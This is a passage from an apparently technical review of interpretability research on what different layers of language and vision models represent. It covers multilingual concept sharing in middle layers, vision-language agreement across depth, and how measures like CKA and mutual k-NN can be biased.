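In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models to find out what layers at different depths do. Most of these changes did little harm, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. The exceptions were at the ends of the models, where deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

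The team proposes that models process text in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning | Simple classifiers can read more facts from the activations, but the next token is still unclear |
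| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens, from about halfway | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, peaking at a relative depth of about 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

Some of this evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to see which next token that layer would predict. In the first half of the models' layers, these predictions were still far from the final one.

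Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that some kinds of token may follow a different course. The stages also describe only the kind of work layers do, so two models could both have a feature-engineering stage but build different features in it.

### Where the most reusable information lies

If middle layers hold meaning and late layers prepare a particular token, middle layers should be more useful for other tasks. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 tasks of classifying, grouping or ranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for standard next-token transformers, for Mamba and for BERT.

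They link this advantage to compression, which they measure by the entropy of the token vectors within one text. If pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction, then

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Four equal shares give an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.17. In Pythia, entropy dipped in the middle layers, and it dipped further in larger models. This is consistent with the peak in intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found when they compared different texts rather than the tokens of a single text. The tokens of one text could become more alike while the texts stay distinct.

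Skean and colleagues also tested five vision transformers. In four of them, which were trained with labels, with altered pictures or by filling in hidden patches, the features kept improving up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its best layers were in the middle, where its entropy also dipped. They conclude that next-item prediction causes the pattern in both language and vision models, but they tested only one vision model trained this way. Compression also cannot be the whole explanation. BERT, which does not predict the next token, showed little compression, yet its intermediate layers also outperformed its last.

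*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compare language models with fMRI recordings, and found support for the idea that intermediate layers also match brain activity better than other layers do.

### Translation as a test

A layer can be useful without resembling the corresponding layer of another model. Translation tests more directly whether a layer represents meaning, because a sentence and its translation share their meaning but few of their tokens. Most of these studies pass both languages through a single model, so they can show whether a representation stays similar when the wording changes, but not whether independently trained models learn similar representations.

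Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models a few French words with their Chinese translations, then a French word such as "fleur" to translate. They chose words with a single-token translation in both Chinese and English. With the logit lens, they tracked the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent, "flower", at every layer. The largest model has 80 layers, and its predictions went through three phases:

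- In layers 1 to 40, neither word was likely.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word was more likely.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, rather than that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. They suggest these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because about 90% of Llama-2's training text was English. They measured how much of the activation vector lay in directions that affect the token scores. On their scale, this was only about 20% until layer 70, when it rose towards 30%, so most of the vector in the middle layers carries something other than a next word. The logit lens can't fully test their explanation, since it detects only the part of the vector that affects the token scores.

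In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) passed 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models. At each layer, they took the average cosine similarity between the activations for a sentence and its translation, and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

The meaning that translations share in the middle layers does not have to take the form of English or any other single language. When Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, was given English text, the logit lens produced mainly Chinese tokens from its middle layers. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no dominant language in its middle layers, but those layers still represented translations similarly.

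### Does the model use what the languages share?

Similar activations might be a by-product that later layers don't use, so researchers have also tested whether changing them affects the output. Wu and colleagues took the middle-layer activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added the difference to Llama-3's activations as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as doing the same with words in the text's own language.

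An arithmetic test showed that the change affects more than the next word. The model had to complete sums such as "4=1+3". The team added the difference between the activations for "two" and "three" to make the model write 2 instead of 3. At the best settings, it did so in over 90% of cases and then wrote "+1", which kept the sum correct.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, asked whether a model represents a concept separately from its language. They ran Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, on two prompts. One asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. They copied the activation of the last token at one layer of the book prompt into the same layer of the lemon prompt, and let the model finish:

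| Layer copied (counting from 0) | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The output language therefore enters the last token's vector a few layers before the concept does. So the middle layers are not language-neutral, since from layer 12 onwards they encode which language to produce.

Despite these results, each language could still have its own version of each concept. To test this, the team averaged the activations for one concept across several languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt. Translation improved, in this model and in others including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, whereas averaging separate versions should have produced a mixture that the model couldn't use. The simplest explanation is that the activations share a component across languages, which averaging preserves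 while partly cancelling their differences.

### Features shared by many languages

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count the features shared between languages at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They studied 15 languages and assigned each feature to every language in which it was active at least half as often as in the language where it was active most often.

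Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Those shared by two to eight languages, and the 540 specific to one language, were concentrated in the middle to late layers. Suppressing the features specific to a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages.

This fits the idea that late layers turn meaning back into particular words. The layers near the input fit less well, because one would expect language-specific features there too. Those features may be missing because Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language, and a feature for a single word would rarely be active that often. For the same reason, few of the features they counted are likely to stand for specific concepts such as lemons.

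### Two languages with one grammar at the top

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why representations of translations should be most similar in the middle layers. It assumes that text has a hidden hierarchy in which all languages share the upper levels but differ in the lower ones, such as vocabulary and local grammar.

They study this with artificial languages in which every sentence is generated from a tree. A symbol at the top level, L, expands into s symbols at the level below, and each of these expands in turn down to level 0, where the symbols are the tokens. Every symbol has m possible expansions, and no two symbols share one, so a complete group of s symbols identifies its parent. In the main experiments, L = 4 and s = 2, so each sentence has 2⁴ = 16 tokens. Each level has a vocabulary of 16 symbols, and m = 4.

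Two languages share the same rules at the upper levels of the tree but use different rules and symbols at the lower levels. To make a sentence and its translation, the team generates the upper part of the tree once and then completes it separately in each language.

The best possible way to predict the next token in such a language is belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages between neighbouring points of the tree. Each message lists how strongly the evidence supports each possible symbol at one point. There are two kinds:

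- The upward message u at level ℓ is about the latest token's ancestor at that level. It uses only the tokens seen so far that descend from that ancestor.
- The downward message d at level ℓ is about the next token's ancestor at that level, and it uses all the tokens seen so far. At level 0, it gives the probability of each possible next token.

In an invented example, symbol P expands into (x, y) or (x, z), and Q expands into (x, x) or (y, x). The text so far ends with an x that begins a new group. Both of P's expansions begin with x, but only one of Q's does, so the upward message is 2/3 for P and 1/3 for Q.

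If the earlier text makes P nine times as likely as Q, the two matching expansions of P have weight 0.9 each, and the one for Q has weight 0.1. Dividing by the total of 1.9 gives next-token probabilities of 0.47 for y, 0.47 for z and 0.05 for x. If P and Q were equally likely, each token would have a probability of 1/3. Predicting the next token therefore requires both the high-level context and the low-level detail that the group began with x.

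### Seven steps with four levels

Computing the messages takes 2L − 1 steps, because each message depends on earlier ones. Doshi and colleagues build a theoretical network in which each layer computes one message and stores it beside those from earlier layers. After the network uses an upward message, that message's strength halves at each further layer.

With four levels, there are seven steps. Suppose that the two lowest levels, 0 and 1, are specific to each language and that the rest are shared:

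| Step | New message | What it is about | Shared between languages? | Earlier messages still stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | Latest token's ancestor at level 1 | No | None |
| 2 | u₂ | Latest token's ancestor at level 2 | Yes | u₁ |
| 3 | u₃ | Latest token's ancestor at level 3 | Yes | u₁, u₂ |
| 4 | d₃ | Next token's ancestor at level 3 | Yes | u₁, u₂, ½u₃ |
| 5 | d₂ | Next token's ancestor at level 2 | Yes | u₁, ½u₂, ¼u₃ |
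| 6 | d₁ | Next token's ancestor at level 1 | No | ½u₁, ¼u₂, ⅛u₃ |
| 7 | d₀ | Next token | No | Fainter traces of the upward messages |

Steps 2 to 5 compute beliefs about shared variables. At step 4, everything the layer stores except u₁ is about shared variables, so a sentence and its translation should have very similar representations there. They should still differ slightly because the network keeps u₁, which it later uses to choose a next token in the right language.

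The number of shared steps depends on how much the languages have in common. If only level 0 differs, six of the seven messages are about shared variables. If levels 0 to 2 differ, only two are, u₃ and d₃. If two models read the same language, all seven are shared, so the theory gives no reason to expect a peak in the middle. This fits Wolfram and Schein's results, which showed a peak in the middle for translations but not when both models read the same web text.

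### Do trained models follow the prediction?

Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on these languages and compared 2,048 pairs of translated sentences. Similarity was low near the input, highest in the middle and low again near the output, as in the theoretical network. Similarity was lower when the languages shared fewer levels. Two measures, information imbalance and mutual k-NN, showed the same pattern.

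The same profile appeared when the team trained a separate transformer on each language and compared the two. This result is the most relevant to independently trained networks. The models had different vocabularies and shared no weights, so their agreement must come from the structure the languages share.

Similarity between the languages appeared only as the number of training sentences grew. A model learns the rules from the lowest level up, so with little data it never reaches the rules the languages share.

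The theory also led to a new prediction about real language models. If a middle layer combines a new, abstract message with older, language-specific ones, then removing the older ones should make translations more similar. The older messages are already present in the layer before, so a linear fit can estimate them:

novelty at layer k = hₖ − (hₖ₋₁W + b),

where hₖ is the activation vector at layer k, and W and b are fitted to predict it from the previous layer. For example, let layer 3 hold (u₁, u₂, u₃) and layer 2 hold (u₁, u₂). The fit can reproduce u₁ and u₂ exactly, so only the part of u₃ that it cannot predict remains.

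The team tested this on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences from the European Parliament and their Romanian and Polish translations. At most layers, the novelty was more similar across languages than the full activations were. This supports the idea that layers carry surface details forward alongside more abstract content. It is weaker evidence for belief propagation, because any model that builds abstract features while keeping surface details could show the same effect.

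### The same shape in different places

Two languages can have similar geometry in a model without using the same directions in its activation space. Suppose that a layer has four neurons and represents three concepts as follows (the values are invented):

| Concept | In language A | In language B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |

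The two languages have the same geometry, with equal distances between concepts, but they use different coordinates. A classifier trained on language A would learn to recognise cars from the second neuron, which is always 0 in language B.

To test for shared coordinates, Doshi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read a shared variable from the activations for one language, then applied them to the other. When each sentence in the model's training data was in only one language, the classifiers transferred poorly however many sentences the model had seen, even though the two languages' activations had similar geometry. They transferred once some sentences mixed the languages, as when a bilingual speaker switches partway through. The number of training sentences needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

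In the translation experiments, adding an English "Good" vector to a Chinese text can work only if the two languages share some coordinates. Averaging a concept's activations across languages also relies on shared coordinates. The results therefore show more than similar geometry, but only within a single model.

### Fixed trees and a shortcut

Every sentence in the main artificial languages has the same tree shape and length, but a reader of real text must also work out how the words group together. In a further test, each symbol could expand into either two or three others, and similarity in trained transformers still peaked at intermediate layers.

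The theory also includes an assumption about how a network stores its messages. Belief propagation determines what to compute, but it does not require that there be one message per layer or that used messages be halved. Doshi and colleagues chose halving because it matched the trained transformers best, though other rates of fading gave the same general profile. A linear fit from the transformer's layers also predicted the theoretical layers well.

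A greater difficulty is that a network can solve the task without a peak in the middle. With fixed trees, it can compute the upward messages as before and then combine them all in one final step instead of descending gradually. Similarity between the languages would then peak just before the last layer. Trained transformers moved towards this shortcut when no sentences mixed the two languages. The main experiments used a mixing rate of 10%, which consistently produced the gradual descent. Mixing may favour gradual descent because the model must work out which language's rules apply to each part of a sentence.

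Doshi and colleagues expect natural language to favour the gradual descent too, because its tree shapes vary and the shortcut works only if the shape is known in advance. The late rise of the target language in Llama-2 is consistent with this but does not show that the model passes through the theory's sequence of messages.

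## At what depth do vision and language models agree?

A photograph and its caption share content but almost no surface detail. Researchers can use such pairs to compare a vision model trained only on pictures with a language model trained only on text. They pass the photographs through the vision model and the captions through the language model, then compute mutual k-NN for every pair of layers. The only change from earlier comparisons is that a photograph's neighbours are other photographs and a caption's neighbours are other captions.

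In most of the models tested so far, agreement between vision and language models is weak near the input and strongest in the later layers, but even there it is far weaker than the agreement between two vision models or two language models.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, made the test well known. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things; images and text correspond to the shadows.

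They support the hypothesis with an argument about an idealised world made of separate events. A camera or a writer records each event, and different events always produce different records. Some contrastive learners, trained to tell whether two records come from nearby moments, end up with inner products that equal, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

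where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of records, leads in 5%, and both together in 4%. Then PMI is log(0.04 / 0.005) = log 8 ≈ 2.08. If dogs and leads were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5% of records and the PMI would be 0. (These figures are invented.) Switching from photographs to sentences only renames the events, so every PMI stays the same. The two learners therefore arrive at the same inner products.

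Real captions violate the one-to-one assumption. "A dog on a lead" fits countless photographs, and perhaps no photograph could express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expect agreement to rise only up to a limit set by how much information the image and caption share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised agreement.

The main finding of "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" was that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

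The argument about PMI applies to a finished representation, so it can't be used to predict the depth at which vision and language models agree. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only the best-matching pair of layers, so the original results don't show how agreement varies with depth. Later studies, including *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, have also reported only the best-matching pair.

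### Every layer against every other

Herbst and colleagues instead published the scores for all pairs of layers. They used 1,024 Wikipedia photographs with their captions and k = 10, as in the original test. In one comparison, they paired DINOv3, a vision model trained on pictures without labels or captions, with the language model Qwen3-8B.

Agreement appeared mainly in the later layers. It peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of 24 in DINOv3 and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, or relative depths of about 0.88 and 0.83. This peak is nearly 15 times the chance value of about 0.0098. Even for unrelated models, the highest score among several hundred layer pairs will be slightly above chance. Some studies calibrate their scores to correct for this, but the correction is small compared with the gap here.

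Other scores on the same photographs and captions help to show how large 0.143 is:

| Comparison | Highest mutual k-NN | Neighbours shared, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.0098 | 0.1 |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B | 0.143 | 1.4 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 0.199 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, images and text | 0.224 | 2.2 |
| Two language models | About 0.5 | 5 |
| Two vision models | 0.538 | 5.4 |

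CLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B were trained on images and text together to match the two. Even they share only about two neighbours in ten here, so part of the gap between 0.143 and 0.5 must come from the data. Wikipedia captions are short and noisy, and may give a name or date that nobody could infer from the picture. On two datasets where people wrote captions to describe what they saw, the best separately trained pairs scored above 0.3, which was higher than CLIP on the same data but well below the score for two models of the same kind.

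The final layers never gave the highest score, and sometimes their score was far below it. For language models, this fits the evidence that the last layers prepare a particular next token. A study that compared only final layers would underestimate how much the models share.

Pairs of models of the same kind showed different patterns. The two vision models scored above 0.3 in three broad blocks of layers, with the highest score among the later layers. Across many early and middle layers, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.5 with NV-Embed-v2, a language model adapted to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Two ordinary language models often agreed most in later layers. The depth at which a language model agrees most with another model therefore depends partly on the other model.

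### A small part of each layer

Herbst and colleagues also tested how much of each layer is needed to preserve the agreement. They computed each layer's principal components separately for each model, discarded the smaller ones and recomputed the score. On the Wikipedia pairs, keeping enough components to cover 40% of the variance preserved or slightly improved the agreement for most models. The language models' layers had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 were enough to capture most of the agreement, although much stronger compression destroyed it.

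The result shows that the agreement lies mostly in directions along which activations vary a lot, as Kornblith and colleagues found for vision networks that differed only in random seed. The two models may still share fewer than 100 dimensions, because each model's components come from that model alone and some may have no counterpart in the other.

### Predicting one model from the other

Mutual k-NN gives one score for a pair of layers, so it cannot show whether one layer contains more information about the other than vice versa. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) tested this by predicting each model's activations from the other's. It used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, on 1,000 photographs and captions, and scored the predictions on held-out pairs. The vision models were mainly versions of DINOv2, the predecessor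 of DINOv3, and the language models came from the BLOOM and OpenLLaMA families.

Predictions generally improved with depth in both models and were best in the middle to late layers. Early language layers could already predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well.

He et al. conclude that language models abstract away from surface form sooner than vision models do. A simpler explanation is that captions already name much of what is in an image, while a vision model has to identify it from pixels. Averaging the token vectors in an early language layer gives something close to a list of the caption's words. If that list includes "dog" and "beach", a linear map can predict a good deal about what a late vision layer will represent.

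One of the paper's tests gives this explanation some support. With the main set of models, scrambling the captions' word order or keeping only their nouns did not make them worse at predicting the vision model, but with three other families of language models, both changes made the predictions somewhat worse.

They also edited the photographs, this time comparing only the second-to-last layers. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees did not reduce agreement, and removing the colour had little or no effect. Removing the background reduced agreement, and removing the foreground objects instead reduced it more. The models therefore seem to agree more about which objects and surroundings a picture contains than about its general appearance.

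Agreement also rose when the team averaged the vectors of several captions for one photograph (up to about ten) or of several generated pictures for one caption (up to about seven). Averaging partly cancels details that appear in only one caption or picture and keeps the content they have in common. It gave no benefit when the photographs and captions were mismatched.

### Where the vision model keeps its meaning

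The match with language does not always come late in the vision model. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) compared two vision models with very different objectives. DINOv2 learns to produce matching outputs for altered versions of the same picture, while Image-GPT learns to predict the next pixel, much as a language model predicts the next token.

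They first looked for the layers that carry meaning, using 1,000 pairs of different photographs from the same ImageNet category. They measured information imbalance, which Cheng and colleagues used for language models. It runs from near 0 (a close match) to about 1 (no relation). In DINOv2, the imbalance fell steadily to about 0.35 at the last layer. In Image-GPT, it fell to a minimum of about 0.65 at a relative depth of 0.42, then rose to about 0.85 at the end.

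The same layers gave the best match with text. The team passed captions through DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and took a layer about 60% of the way through, in the region where translations had matched best:

| Vision model | Layer that matched text best | Text predicting images | Images predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Last | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Image-GPT | About 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

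Text again predicted images better than images predicted text. For DINOv2, a caption's nearest neighbour ranked, on average, about 5% of the way down the list of images, compared with about 15% in the reverse direction. Two photographs may be close because of their lighting or composition, which their captions are unlikely to mention.

The difference between the two vision models supports the idea that the training objective determines where the shared content lies. Image-GPT, like a language model, must turn general content back into detail at the end, while DINOv2 does not have to. This fits the theory of shared upper levels, although that theory concerns text. It also agrees with Skean and colleagues' results for AIM, which also predicts the next part of an image.

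The best layer that Acevedo and colleagues found for DINOv2 is harder to reconcile with Herbst and colleagues' finding that final layers were never the best. The two teams used different measures and captions, and Acevedo and colleagues averaged over all the patches of an image, whereas Herbst and colleagues used only the class token. Until someone varies these choices one at a time, the evidence supports placing the best layer of models like DINOv2 late in the network, but not at a particular layer.

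### A match from layer one in Gemma 3

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all of this. It reports that in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts both text and images, the representations of text and images match for many concepts in the first layer.

Their method creates an image instead of searching for one. To test the concept "Jupiter" at some layer, they take the model's activation for the word and subtract the average activation for 100 other words, which leaves what is distinctive about Jupiter. They then start from a plain grey image and adjust it over 600 steps so that its activations at that layer point in the same direction as the word's.

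An unrestricted search would probably find a meaningless pattern that happens to produce the right activations. To make this less likely, the team builds the image from components at many resolutions from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and at each step randomly shifts it and adds noise. They then ask a different model, GPT-5, what the image shows. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the word's activation must have corresponded to something about how Jupiter looks.

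The team tested over 100 concepts at seven of Gemma 3's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the images of animals and activities and about 70% of those of seasons. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Recognition collapsed for nearly every category at layers 15 and 20, and recovered only partly in later layers. The team tested a similar type of model, InternVL 3 8B, only on animals and found no collapse, so the collapse may be specific to Gemma 3.

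The recognition rates may overstate the agreement. GPT-5 was told the category, and a guess among four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without this hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some images contained the written name of the concept instead of a picture of it, and the team did not count how many. The method could also miss real agreement, because a failed search doesn't prove that there is no match.

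Even if we accept the result, it answers a different question from the one Herbst and colleagues asked. "Layer one" here means the first layer of the language part of Gemma 3. An image reaches that layer only after passing through a complete, already trained vision encoder. That encoder is a version of SigLIP, a model that learned by matching images with captions. Gemma 3 then trained on images and text together, which encouraged it to put image vectors into a form that its language layers could use. Its result therefore shows how early a single system can bring its two inputs together. DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B had no such training in common, so their agreement is evidence about what networks learn independently.

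An early match may also matter little to how such a model works. *DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA, which also connects a vision encoder to a language model, image and text vectors interact mostly in the intermediate layers. Versions trained with the image vectors skipping the first four layers performed at least as well on average as the original. Skipping eight layers lowered average performance by about 1%.

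### Which content do the models share?

The 1,024 Wikipedia pairs cover so many subjects that two models can share neighbours because nothing closer is available. If the set contains only a few cars, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour in both models. With thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, and in the language model a caption about the same make.

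In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 photographs and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million pairs. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. When they set k to 1% of the collection's size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

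A score of 0.008 is still far above chance in such a large collection, so the models still agree to some extent. But they mostly agree on an item's broad neighbourhood and differ on which members of it are closest.

Better captions close only part of the gap. The team used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, although different language models still agreed closely with one another. The details were therefore present in the text, but the language models represented them differently from the vision models.

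The team summarises this as shared coarse categories with a different fine order inside them. Some of its own figures suggest that, given long captions, the models also share a fair amount of the order within a category. The team correlated the vision and language models' distances between photographs, and compared each result with the correlation between two vision models. Within single categories, the correlation between vision and language was 77% to 85% of that between the two vision models. For all photographs together, it was only 51% to 58%.

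He et al. also argue that the agreement captures subtle distinctions. When people chose between two pictures generated from the same prompt, the pictures they preferred matched the text better. This is weaker evidence for fine agreement than it sounds, because people may have rejected a picture for an obvious fault, such as a missing object.

Researchers dispute whether better language models agree more with vision models, which also bears on what the two kinds of model share. Koepke and colleagues wrote in an abstract released in April 2026 that this trend "does not hold for newer models". In the current version of the paper, they qualify this claim. They report that agreement levels off for recent models as performance improves on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continues to rise with performance on tests of predicting text and of common sense.

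Herbst and colleagues reply that the Wikipedia captions obscure the trend. Across 21 language models, they correlated scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with agreement with DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset of long, careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the accuracy and relevance of a caption seem to matter more than its length.

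Both results can be true. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to older models and tested whether it predicted the newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues computed a single correlation across old and new models together. That correlation can be strong even if the best models have stopped improving.

On DOCCI, agreement with DINOv3 correlated with accuracy on school science questions (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on arithmetic word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that science questions draw on knowledge about the world that vision models may represent in a similar way, whereas mathematical reasoning is less closely tied to what photographs show.

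## How much of a depth profile comes from the measuring method?

A depth profile reflects what networks have learned, but it also depends on the inputs, the width of the layers, the number of layer pairs searched and the similarity measure. These factors affect some layers more than others. Shared inputs mainly raise scores in the layers near the input, while width can raise the score of any layer whose activations spread over many dimensions.

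### Similarity inherited from the images

Two photographs with similar pixels usually have similar activations in the first few layers of any network, trained or not. Two networks can therefore have similar activations for the same pairs of photographs simply because both networks' activations reflect pixel similarity. Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with the first layer of ResNet-18 in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by adding separate noise to every weight of a trained one. Linear CKA was 0.99 between these two networks and 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

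Their correction removes whatever the pixels predict. Let K⁰ be the table of inner products between the images themselves, and K the table for one layer. The corrected table is

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².

This α brings αK⁰ as close as possible to K. The team then removes any negative eigenvalues from the two networks' corrected tables and computes CKA from the results.

In an invented example, three pairs of images have pixel similarities of (2, 2, 1), and two networks give the same pairs similarities of (5, 3, 2) and (3, 5, 2). Without centring, the cosine between the two networks' lists is 34/38, or about 0.89. For both networks α = 18/9 = 2, and subtracting α times the pixel similarities, (4, 4, 2), leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). These have a cosine of −1, so all the agreement came from the pixels.

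In the ResNet comparison, the correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored as more similar.

The correction can also move the depth at which networks seem to diverge. Cui and colleagues compared 50 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks made by adding noise:

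| Block | Pairs detected by CKA | Pairs detected by corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% |

Under plain CKA, the networks appear to have learned nothing in common after block 2, while under corrected CKA this appears to be true only after block 4. The result also depends on the choice of random network. When the random networks were made by shuffling the trained weights instead of adding noise, plain CKA detected shared learning in every pair in block 3 and in 28% of pairs in block 4.

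The networks may still share something in the deepest blocks, despite the zeros there. Cui and colleagues suggest that the late layers differ because the two datasets have different categories, but they acknowledge that their correction may work less well for deep layers, since the influence of the pixels may no longer simply add to everything else.

Among ResNet-18s trained from different seeds, each layer's best match was the same layer in the other network, both before and after the correction. Shared inputs therefore raise the depth profile near the input, but they don't cause corresponding layers to match best.

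Researchers can also account for shared inputs by comparing scores with those from untrained networks. The random networks that Cui and colleagues use don't quite provide this baseline, because their weights are noisy or shuffled versions of trained weights, which differ from ordinary starting weights. Cui and colleagues' correction can also remove too much, including any pixel similarity that training preserves because it helps with the task.

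### Width and the number of inputs

Two unrelated layers rarely have a CKA of exactly zero. In any finite sample, unrelated neurons correlate slightly by chance, and CKA squares these correlations before adding them, so positive and negative ones can't cancel. For unrelated layers with dₓ and dᵧ uncorrelated neurons of variance 1, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected sum of squared covariances over n inputs is

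dₓdᵧ / (n − 1).

The denominator of CKA grows more slowly with width, so chance CKA grows roughly as d/n while d is small compared with n. If both layers have width d and normally distributed activations, it comes to about d/(n + d):

| Width of both layers | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs | Chance mutual k-NN, 1,024 inputs, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
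| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.0098 |

The chance value of mutual k-NN stays the same because every input has exactly k neighbours however many neurons the layer has.

Width also inflates CKA when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share a signal that gives them a true CKA of, say, 0.25, the measured value still approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed. Independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so both tables of inner products contain little except each input's product with itself, and they look the same.

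The neurons in real layers are correlated, which makes the effect smaller than in the table. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average chance CKA for any two layers as

√(PₓPᵧ) / (n − 1), where P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

and the λᵢ are the variances along a layer's principal components. P is the layer's effective dimension. Ten equal variances give P = 10, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. Two layers with 4,096 neurons but an effective dimension of 50 have a chance CKA of 50/1,023, or about 0.05, instead of 0.80.

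Chance CKA can therefore rise and fall with depth even in a transformer whose layers all have the same width. A CKA peak in the middle of a language model could come from a peak in effective dimension there. Cheng and colleagues' main evidence avoids this problem because it uses the ranks of neighbours.

Width is unlikely to explain why vision networks become less similar with depth. Convolutional networks usually have more channels in later layers, which would tend to hide a decline when researchers take one value per channel. Kapoor and colleagues also scored their fits on held-out images, where unrelated layers should score near zero at any width. Mehrer and colleagues correlated distances between images, and Gröger and colleagues found that the chance value of such correlations also stays near zero. The CKA of 0.99 that Cui and colleagues reported between random networks is more vulnerable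 to the effect of width, because they used only 20 images.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers who don't know which layers correspond often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and models with 24 and 36 layers have 864.

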